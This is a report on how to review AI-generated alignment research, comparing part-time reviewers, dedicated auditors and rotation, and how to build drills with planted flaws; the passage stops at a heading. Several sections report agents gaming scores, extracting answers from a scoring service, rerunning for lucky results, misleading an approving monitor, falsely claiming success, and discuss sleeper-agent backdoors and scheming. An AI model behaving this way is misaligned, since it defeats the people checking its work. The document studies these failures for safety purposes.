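# Dedicated auditors or part-time reviewers for AI-generated alignment research

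## The choice between dedicated auditors and researchers who review part-time

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Alignment concerns a system's motives rather than its competence or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that an aligned system may try to follow an instruction and fail, or may loyally help a fraudster. Researchers propose training methods, build tests for deception, study the internal workings of models and prove theorems about idealised agents. The field is small. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk at about 100 when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model and about 600 by 2025.

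AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision, now do part of this work. Current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results if they are given a description and some oversight. Transformer also describes agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that design evaluations and investigate new models on their own. Here, "AI-generated alignment research" means proposals, experiments, code, analyses and papers on making AI systems safe, produced mainly by such agents.

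When an AI agent reports a research result, somebody has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method cuts the rate at which a model lies about its own mistakes from 12% to 3%. A reviewer first reads the write-up to check whether it supports the claim, whether the comparison model got the same amount of training, and whether "lying" in the test means what the title implies. Next the reviewer reruns the agent's code, perhaps with different random seeds, to see whether the 3% figure holds up. The reviewer then probes the result under conditions the agent did not choose, and might reword the prompts, swap in another model, or look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. Finally, the reviewer accepts the result, rejects it or sends it back for repair. Reading takes hours, while rerunning and probing can take days and use computing time,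 so a reviewer in a hurry will tend to stop at reading. An error that gets through may end up in an overall safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of research to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of flaws present that the reviewer finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly calls flawed. Suppose eight of twenty write-ups contain one flaw each. A reviewer who catches six of the eight flaws and wrongly calls three of the twelve sound write-ups flawed has a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. On ordinary work, nobody can compute either rate with confidence, because nobody knows how many flaws there are. Planted flaws, which are errors deliberately put into a piece of research, avoid this problem. A drill is a practice review of material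 with planted flaws, followed by scoring and feedback. Drills can also test calibration, the match between a reviewer's stated confidence and how often the reviewer is right. A calibrated reviewer who claims to be 80% sure is right about eight times in ten. All of this is harder on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree, such as judging whether a given test of deception really measures deception.

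### A team of ten

A hypothetical safety team of ten has agents that produce new results every week. Everyone works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, and a careful review takes ten hours. These figures are illustrative. The team sets aside a fifth of its time for review, which is 80 hours a week, or enough for eight reviews. It can staff those hours in three ways.

All ten researchers on the team can keep producing research and spend one day a week reviewing. This would make them part-time reviewers, active researchers who spend a minority of their working time checking others' research. Alternatively, two of the ten can stop producing research and become dedicated auditors, whose main job is finding flaws in others' research. The team can also rotate, with pairs taking turns auditing full-time for ten weeks, so that everyone serves one term a year.

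| Arrangement | Who reviews in a given week | Reviews per reviewer per year | Time away from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone part-time | All ten, 8 hours each | 40, spread over the year | One day a week |
| Two dedicated auditors | The same two, 40 hours each | 200 | Permanent |
| Rotation | A changing pair, 40 hours each | 40, in one block | Ten weeks a year |

The team gets 400 reviews a year in every row of the table, so the choice matters only if who does the reviewing changes what the reviews catch or the producers' output.

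The best argument for keeping everyone part-time is that reviewers need to know how research is currently done. Somebody who ran a similar experiment last month knows which numbers look too good and which software library fails silently. Ten part-timers also cover more specialisms than two auditors can, and one person's blind spot affects a tenth of the results instead of half. The founders of a new journal for alignment research favour part-time review. In their April 2026 plan, *An Alignment Journal*, they write that "it would be bad to have full-time reviewers" who had given up their own research, and suggest that researchers spend varying shares of their working hours on reviewing, from 0 to 25%. They give no data for this opinion. The one-day-a-week team falls within their range.

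The case for dedicated auditors is that they get more practice and are better protected from competing pressures. An auditor who does two hundred reviews a year does five times as many as a part-timer, and if skill at finding flaws grows with practice and feedback, the difference should be noticeable. Part-time reviewers also tend to put off reviews when a deadline approaches. *An Alignment Journal*, the first announcement from the journal's managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, makes a similar complaint that peer review is a public good in short supply because individual reviewers gain little from doing it. A dedicated auditor has no paper of their own to get back to, and can deliver bad news more easily because the colleague receiving it won't be reviewing the auditor's paper next month.

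Rotation aims to give researchers concentrated practice at auditing without losing touch with research. A researcher on a ten-week term reviews four results a week, enough to see the same mistake recur across several agents' work. They then return to producing research, where what they learned may help prevent the mistake. Over a few years the whole team learns to audit. The drawbacks are a changeover every ten weeks, with half-finished reviews to hand on, and a forty-week gap in which the skill may fade. Rotation also brings back reciprocity, since this term's auditor knows that the authors under review will later take their own turn as auditors.

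Sceptics doubt that the choice matters much, because they think human review is too weak under any arrangement. Part of their argument is about volume. The team of ten can review everything if the agents produce eight results a week, but only a tenth if they produce eighty. Suppose dedicated auditors catch 60% of the flaws in the results they examine and part-time reviewers catch 40%. With full coverage, dedicated auditors would catch 20 more flaws in every hundred. If only a tenth of the results were reviewed, picked at random, they would catch two more.

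The other part is comprehension. Transformer quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's former Superalignment team, writing in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, says models are already better at sounding right than at being right, and that people will find this harder to notice as models improve. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, says one cause is that training penalises a model for problems it flags in its own work, so the model learns not to report them. Changing reviewers' schedules will not help them catch an error that is convincing enough to fool all of them.

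The comprehension argument applies most strongly to systems that do not exist yet. Leike himself, now at Anthropic, hopes for an easier target than aligning a superhuman system directly, namely a model that is about as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. Today's misbehaving models also tend to spell out their reasoning in plain English, according to Transformer, though the transcripts are not always faithful. Human reviewers may therefore still catch a good share of the problems in what they examine during the automation window, the time between AI becoming able to do much alignment research and AI becoming dangerously capable. The volume argument already applies, but mostly to review at random. What a team reviews matters nearly as much as who reviews it, because a team that picks out the few results on which a safety assessment depends can keep much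 of the benefit of better reviewers even when it reads only a tenth of the output.

### Dedicated review inside a laboratory

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team comes close to being a group of dedicated auditors. Evan Hubinger announced it in January 2024, with a brief to attack the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail. In an October 2024 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) described the team's two jobs. One is required by the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. Staff who evaluate a new model write a report on its capabilities and, if those capabilities call for protections, a second report on the safeguards. Hubinger's team looks for flaws in both reports, as a "second line of defense", before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do with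 the model.

The other job is research, mostly on what the team calls model organisms. These are models, built or found by the team, that misbehave in a known way, and the team studies them much as biologists study a disease by giving it to mice. In its "sleeper agents" work, the team made models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the date appeared to be the following year, and found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Reviewers can use such models to test safety arguments, roughly as planted flaws are used to test reviewers. Hubinger explained that an argument for a model's safety is no good if it would also have cleared a model known to be dangerous.

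The team's members have a standing duty to review, but they also produce research, so they are not dedicated auditors in the strict sense. Hubinger did not say how they divide their time.

The fullest public account of the Stress-Testing team's reviewing comes from a trial run in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote an external one. Bowman said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), that the Stress-Testing team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, checked the facts throughout and redid much of the analysis independently.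 Both reviews endorsed the risk level but doubted the argument or the evidence in places. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

This is testimony from the reviewed party that review changed the work, and it counts for something because authors have little reason to exaggerate how much their critics taught them. It doesn't include a detection rate, and it is little help in judging speed. The first report took about six months and came out at the end of October, when the model it covered had been on release since May. Bowman expects later rounds to go faster. Most of the time went on gathering information, which meant asking hundreds of people about who would notice a given misbehaviour and how quickly they would respond.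 Some findings were mundane, such as a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that proved to matter for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe in the analysis. The report's authors did this work, not the auditors, so it is evidence for long and undivided attention more than for a separate job title.

Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing team was still reviewing in 2026. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it also received a draft of the team's own review. METR thought the risk report generally represented its evidence clearly but disagreed with its reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement concerned the alignment tests, which may be less sensitive than they look if the model can detect that it is being evaluated. For its later report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the team the passages it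 had removed from the public version. Hubinger still listed himself as head of the team in June 2026.

AI-generated alignment research can borrow mainly the form of this review, in which a named team with full access sends a written critique to a decision-maker. The material is rather different, because the team reviews a few long documents assembled by colleagues who can answer questions, whereas agents may produce dozens of short results in a week.

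### Organised part-time review

The new journal pays and credits reviewers in an attempt to make part-time review work. Its founders complain that machine-learning conferences draw reviewers from a restricted pool and leave them rushed and weakly motivated. Online forums are fast but seldom give deep expert review to anything except the most popular posts.

So the journal recruits reviewers from the whole field. Authors may suggest reviewers, but an editor will typically invite at most one of them. The founders also plan to announce submissions publicly so that any researcher can volunteer to review a paper or nominate someone else, and they are testing language models that recommend candidates to the editors. Editors judge volunteers on their expertise, as they do other candidates. *An Alignment Journal* justifies this approach by arguing that interest in a particular paper strongly motivates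 useful reviews, and that conferences mostly waste this interest in the way they assign reviewers.

Reviewers would earn roughly $500–$2,000 a review. One possible schedule pays $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, filed a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one filed two weeks early would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also writes the "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats that appears beside the authors' own abstract. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and the journal then publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. They may also sign the reviewer abstract, which gives them public credit for the work.

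The founders think it is reasonable to spend about $3,000 reviewing a paper, which is 1.5% to 6% of the $50,000–$200,000 it costs to produce a typical research paper in the United States. AI agents could raise that percentage, since they make papers cheaper to produce but don't reduce the cost of an expert's time.

The scheme draws on limited experience. For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, or about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. When the organisers described this, they had not yet paid anyone or surveyed the reviewers, and they could not separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. The founders list other difficulties: disputes over an editor's verdict on quality, editors favouring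 friends, and reviewers who cannot accept payment, including most government employees and some foreign students. They say they will change or scrap the payments if the effects are bad.

Reviewers may use language models freely but remain responsible for what they write. The journal will probably also buy a report from a specialised AI review service. The best known, Refine, costs $30–$50 a paper and takes about half an hour. Reviewers will likely see the AI report only after they have filed their own, because the founders worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgement one sees. If three reviewers read the same AI report before the paper, their reviews may amount to a single opinion, and they are likely to miss whatever the AI missed. Journals commonly keep human reviewers from seeing one another's first reports for the same reason.

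According to *The Alignment Journal*, an announcement of the journal's staff and scope, the journal had eight senior editors by September 2026 and was inviting selected papers, with a plan to open submissions to everyone in October. Its scope limits how much it can show about reviewing agents' work. It covers theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments, with supporting experiments, and excludes most benchmark papers and most model evaluations that lack a theoretical advance. Much of what agents now produce most easily falls into the excluded categories. The managing editors also said at the outset that they had no plans yet to support replications of empirical work. Reviewers are to consider how easily others could reproduce a result, but the design does not include rerunning experiments, which is the check that agents' experiments most need.

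Neither Anthropic's accounts nor the journal's plans compare the three arrangements. The managing editors promise in *An Alignment Journal* to publish turnaround times, reviewer load and author satisfaction, but a journal could do well on all of these while its reviewers missed half the errors. Bowman and colleagues report where the reviewers agreed and what changed afterwards, but not how many flaws the reviewers missed. To compare the arrangements, someone would have to give part-timers, dedicated auditors and researchers on rotation the same results, containing known errors, and the same number of hours, then count how many errors each group caught and how many false alarms it raised.

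## The errors that reviewers of AI-generated alignment research must catch

The choice between part-timers, dedicated auditors and rotating researchers depends partly on what kinds of errors agents actually make, and a fair test of the three would use those errors. Reviewers can catch some of them by reading closely, but others look fine on the page however long a reviewer spends on it. A group at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worries mainly about the second kind. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a laboratory could use agents with no intent to sabotage anything, review their research extensively, and still persuade itself that a dangerous model is safe.

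### How honest agents could produce false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a laboratory that uses its current agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next generation. The findings go into an overall safety assessment, here an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is low enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. They assume that the first agents are not scheming, and they consider only research failures that nobody notices.

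They first separate fuzzy tasks from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts agree on what counts as success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise: people can reliably judge whether a picture contains a bus, though nobody can say exactly what makes it contain one. Supervision is harder when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, because a second and third reviewer repeat the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

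Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark and try again, but an alignment team can't test an advanced model by giving it the means to do serious harm. It measures stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judges how much they reveal about the model it plans to deploy. Even work that looks well defined involves such judgements. An agent that searches automatically for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

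Errors enter individual outputs when people train agents on their own flawed judgements. If the trainers approve of a kind of wrong answer, the agent learns to give it, and reviewers who share the trainers' blind spots will miss it. Agents already make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

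Human research has errors too, so we need reasons to think agents' errors would be harder to find. The most important is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers can see 80. If training eliminates 75 of the visible errors and none of the others, 25 errors remain, and reviewers can see only five of them. The work has improved, but the reviewers' detection rate has dropped from 80% to 20%, although they are as skilled as before.

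Agents also make mistakes that people would not. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test work out what is being tested. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues may never check the file names. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues in a text, so a model might detect a test from clues that no human reviewer would think to look for. The volume of output adds pressure to review quickly. In the longer term, the alignment solution for a superhuman system may rest on concepts that people cannot understand.

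Experience helps reviewers with some of these problems more than others. A reviewer who has seen the telltale file name once will look for it next time, so exposure to many agents' work should help with alien mistakes, and dedicated auditors get the most exposure. Experience is a weaker defence against optimisation pressure, because developers may train the next model on the reviewers' latest verdicts. It doesn't help with arguments that nobody can follow, though such arguments are still only a forecast about future systems.

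### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even if every study in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by the current agents, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Readers don't know that all ten depend on the same assumption, perhaps that the "persona selection model" correctly describes how agents behave. According to this account, a language model learns to play many characters from its training text, and later training selects one of them. Anyone who treats the ten papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the next agent is not scheming.

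They give no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the team initially estimates a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, or odds of one to four. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming, so each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the odds to one to 4,096, or a chance of about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that the ten results don't bear on whether it is. Suppose also that if it is false, the results are not evidence about scheming, so the team is back at its original 20%. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.02% plus 0.1 × 20%, or roughly 2%, more than eighty times the first estimate. Another ninety papers built on the same assumption would leave it at 2%. A single study that raised confidence in the assumption from 90% to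 99% would cut it to about 0.2%.

A reviewer given only one of these papers could find nothing wrong with it and would be right to pass it. Only someone who reads all ten and asks what assumptions they share can see the error. If the hypothetical team of ten part-timers took one paper each, nobody would read the whole set. Two auditors who read all ten would have a better chance of catching the error, but their shared habits of thought would be another source of correlation. Bowkis and colleagues list reviewers' common biases as one such source, along with the agents' shared weights and training data and the field's shared methods.

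Some correlations are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal states. Others exist across a group of papers but not between any two of them, or appear suddenly. For example, if a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. A laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues mention a possible aid from the safety-case literature, a network diagram that records which pieces of evidence depend on which.

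A manager who knows that some of the agents' papers are bad, but not which ones, can give all of them less weight. The laboratory then wastes effort rather than believing false results. This works if the manager roughly knows the error rate and the errors are scattered. If the papers share an assumption, how much less weight to give them depends on how likely that assumption is to be false, and a team that hasn't noticed the assumption can't estimate that.

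The argument bears directly on dedicated auditors. Bowkis and colleagues consider selecting and training judges carefully, giving them better interfaces and organising structured deliberation, but call these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They would rather break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim before a human judge. But they admit that existing methods of this kind have no good way to recombine correlated answers. They also report no experiment on how far trained reviewers fall short. Their claim is therefore a reason to doubt that better reviewers are enough, but it doesn't suggest that they are useless.

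### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). He sorts research by how it can be evaluated. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up. Normal science, such as biology or physics, requires fuzzier judgements about whether an experiment was well designed and what it shows. Experts still have a fairly strong record of evaluating it, because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the long-term future, people can only think and argue, and they tend to keep disagreeing.

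Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science. Experiments on deception or on models' internal workings may be harder to judge than a benchmark score, but he sees them as broadly comparable to experiments in other sciences. He worries most about evaluation failures in conceptual research, which includes threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet. He plans to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, agents could run large numbers of experiments on whether AI debates help judges reach correct answers.

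His target is also modest. He wants AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and for most of the argument he assumes they are not scheming. He accepts that reviewing an AI system's work differs from reviewing a colleague's. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to review the work itself more strictly.

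The two sides nearly agree about safety assessments. Carlsmith grants that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, and this is the step at which the ten papers mislead their readers. The two sides disagree about individual experiments. Carlsmith expects a mistaken interpretation to yield predictions that further experiments can test. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that the link between a test of honesty and a deployed model's behaviour is itself a judgement, and that nobody can check it safely. Physicists were able to keep believing in the aether until experiment and theory proved them wrong, but a laboratory that deploys a misaligned model may get no chance to correct its mistake.

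Whether reviewers can catch an error therefore depends largely on whether a feasible experiment would expose it before deployment. A good reviewer will think of and run an experiment that settles whether a training method reduced lying on a particular test, but no comparable experiment settles whether a model would turn against its operators if it had a real opportunity. Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for the first sort of claim and the pessimism of Bowkis and colleagues for the second, and a safety assessment needs both sorts of claim.

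### Research that a benchmark can score

The record so far is best for the kind of research Carlsmith considers easiest to evaluate. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic staff, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The problem imitates people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. If the teacher is 60% accurate and training on correct answers would give 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

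Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. They also observe that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit quirks of the data and models they work with. The best idea worked on new maths and coding datasets, but another worked only on the maths. A reviewer who had only the original write-up could have suspected that the gains would not fully transfer, but would have needed the new runs to confirm it.

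The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On coding problems, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the candidate programs to see which worked. Some agents trained models from many random seeds, kept the luckiest and built on it. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring service by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The agents found new tricks after the environment was patched.

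Anyone who reads the code and logs can see some of this gaming. The dataset shortcuts are worse because they also passed the standard check, a test on data that differ from the training data. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead. Their experience partly supports Carlsmith, because further experiments revealed what the first ones had missed. But they could score results against correct answers, which nobody has for scheming. They also found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than proposing them would have, at least while the ideas remained understandable.

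*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the larger study. In it, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For every attempt, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any result, an AI monitor checked the code against the rules and the paper, and the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The best methods improved behaviour on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In most cases, they also improved behaviour in audits where another model invents scenarios to provoke the failure.

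For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers never saw a score, while the agents could adjust their methods after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. A reviewer who knows this effect will ask for the winning method to be measured again before believing the margin.

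A second AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. This is encouraging, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

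The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revision dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, those that public benchmarks already measure. The last sentence of the original abstract had already acknowledged this limit. The revision also described the human methods as "one-shot" and changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving", but kept the same headline figures. The original appendix shows why "largely" was needed. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check on general ability would catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse but not smaller losses. A patient reader could have found the mismatch in the first version by comparing its abstract with its appendix.

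### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a metric to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents completed the engineering with only some logistical help from humans, but both of their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

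One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. Its reviewer found the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. The traits studied looked hand-picked, one measure seemed circular, and the paper gave little reason to care about the finding. The other paper was about detecting when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy and saw no original contribution. Both reviewers complained that dense writing hid what the agent had done.

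Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the data went against them, but the datasets were small or artificial, and the agents then presented the weak negative results as findings. This is dangerous in alignment research because safety assessments rely heavily on tests that found no problems. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a hundred independent runs will show no misbehaviour more than a third of the time.

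Experts saw these errors and were confident in their verdicts, so the errors were hardly the invisible ones that Bowkis and colleagues fear. The agents' own AI reviewers also noted many of the same faults, though without ranking them by importance. But the human reviewers had spent months on the exact question, and Kirgis and colleagues write that grading in this depth takes days. A reviewer with ten hours and a general knowledge of the field might have been easier to convince. The study is also small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

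### What each error demands of a reviewer

The table sorts these errors by what a reviewer needs in order to catch them. Some require knowledge of the field, including earlier work, usual methods and what a sound experiment looks like, which favours reviewers who still do research. Others require the patience to read code, logs and appendices to the end, for which protected hours matter more. For the rest, a reviewer may raise the right doubt from reading but needs a new experiment to resolve it, and sometimes no safe experiment exists. Auditors without computing time cannot run the experiments that would resolve these doubts. The marks in the table are judgements based on a handful of cases, and some errors have more than one mark.

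| Error | Example | Needs knowledge of the field | Needs patience | Reading cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data or test cases | Kirgis and colleagues: hand-picked traits in the personas paper | Yes | | |
| Known result presented as a contribution | Kirgis and colleagues: the paper on models for tables | Yes | | |
| Broad negative claim from a few weak tests | Kirgis and colleagues: "no signal works" after a few failed | Yes | | |
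| Claim wider than the results | Chen and colleagues: capability "preserved" while instruction-following fell | | Yes | |
| Lucky reruns and selected seeds | Chen and colleagues: 26 resubmissions of unchanged methods | | Yes | |
| Rule-breaking visible in code or logs | Wen and colleagues: answers extracted from the scoring service | | Yes | |
| Slip that a person would not make | Bowkis and colleagues: a file name that gives away the test | | Yes | |
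| Shortcut peculiar to a dataset | Wen and colleagues: the most frequent maths answer | Yes | | Yes |
| Method that fails on a larger model | Wen and colleagues: the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 | | | Yes |
| Test that does not measure the intended property | Bowkis and colleagues: honesty tests as stand-ins for behaviour after deployment | Yes | | Yes |
| Assumption shared by many studies | Bowkis and colleagues: the ten papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
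| Argument that no person can follow | Bowkis and colleagues: a possible future case | | | Yes |

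## How a drill with planted flaws is built and scored

To learn which reviewers catch such errors, the organiser of a drill takes research that is probably sound, plants flaws in some of it in a controlled way, and mixes the flawed items with untouched ones. Reviewers give a verdict on each item and explain it. The organiser then reveals the answers and scores the reviewers.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how to plant flaws. They built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with a single planted flaw. They built the pairs to test whether language models can tell the two apart, because automated alignment research will need models that can filter out bad experiments. A drill organiser could use the same method to make proposals for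 people to review.

### Making a flawed item

The starting material has to be good, or reviewers will find flaws that nobody planted. Ebadian and colleagues used papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had selected for special presentation between 2024 and 2026. A language model scored each paper on six criteria, including whether it had at least two clearly specified experiments and whether someone could describe them without revealing the paper's identity. A reviewer who recognises the paper can answer from memory. This would be a bigger problem in a drill on alignment research, because the field is small and its members have read many of the same experiments, so unpublished work would be safer.

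A model then lists the facts of one central experiment, such as its data, procedure, measures and controls, and marks whatever the paper leaves out as unspecified. From this list it writes a self-contained proposal of about a thousand words. Several independent runs of a model vote on whether the list matches the paper and whether the proposal matches the list, and another check looks for contradictions within the proposal. An item that fails is repaired once and discarded if it fails again. Without these checks, a flaw the model introduced by accident while rewriting could go unnoticed, and a reviewer who correctly reported it would lose marks.

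To plant the flaw, the model next writes down what it will break, then edits the text, changing as little as it can. The median edit affects 2% of the text. In the earlier example, an agent's new training method makes a model lie less about its mistakes. Suppose that in the sound version, the new model and the comparison model both train for 2,000 steps. In the flawed version, the comparison model trains for only 500, and the rest of the write-up is unchanged.

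Ebadian and colleagues sort the planted flaws into eight types. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the items, and data leakage makes up 2.8%. In another 7.8%, the experiment no longer meets the conditions of a theorem it relies on. The table gives an invented example of each type for the lying experiment.

| Type of flaw | How it might look in the lying experiment |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The new model also gets a different system prompt, which could explain the drop |
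| Unfair comparison | The comparison model gets a quarter of the training |
| Measurement mismatch | The test counts apologies, but the claim is about lies |
| Blocked mechanism | The method teaches a model to admit mistakes, but the tasks are so easy that it makes none |
| Degenerate comparison | Both models refuse every question, so neither can lie |
| Circular evaluation | The AI judge that labels the lies also supplied the training signal |
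| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The argument uses a guarantee for independent samples, but the samples are near-copies |
| Data leakage | The training data include questions from the test |

The flawed version must then pass four more checks, or "gates", which language models also run. The changed detail must differ from the paper, because papers often report several variants of an experiment and the supposed flaw might be one of them. The edit must change the experiment enough that no single implementation fits both the original and flawed descriptions. A reader must be able to detect the flaw from the text provided. Finally, the text must not contain odd phrasing or stray comments that give away which version is flawed.

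Requiring that readers can detect the flaw from the text makes the drill fair, but it also excludes errors that reading cannot settle, such as a training method that stops working on a larger model. Since the items are proposals, they have no code or logs, so reviewers cannot practise spotting a lucky random seed. A team that wants to drill those skills has to plant flaws in whole repositories. To drill spotting an assumption shared by ten papers, it would have to plant the same assumption in a set of papers and give reviewers the whole set.

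Reviewers will learn any giveaways. If they discover that the flawed paragraph is usually the clumsy one, they will score well without getting better at reviewing. Ebadian and colleagues gave their human checkers a practice item with a real flaw, tuning a method on the test data, and a decoy beside it, a harmless phrase about following best practices. An organiser can also make harmless edits to the sound items, so that both sound and flawed items show traces of editing.

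Flaws can also be too easy. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that AI models found them at once, and making better ones required deleting text as well as altering it. Ebadian and colleagues dropped the items that a panel of models answered correctly regardless of which proposal came first. Such filtering keeps a test from becoming trivial, but the detection rate then depends partly on how strictly the organiser filtered. Two reviewers who both score 60%, one on a filtered set and the other on an unfiltered one, are therefore not equally skilled.

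### Checking that the flaw is real

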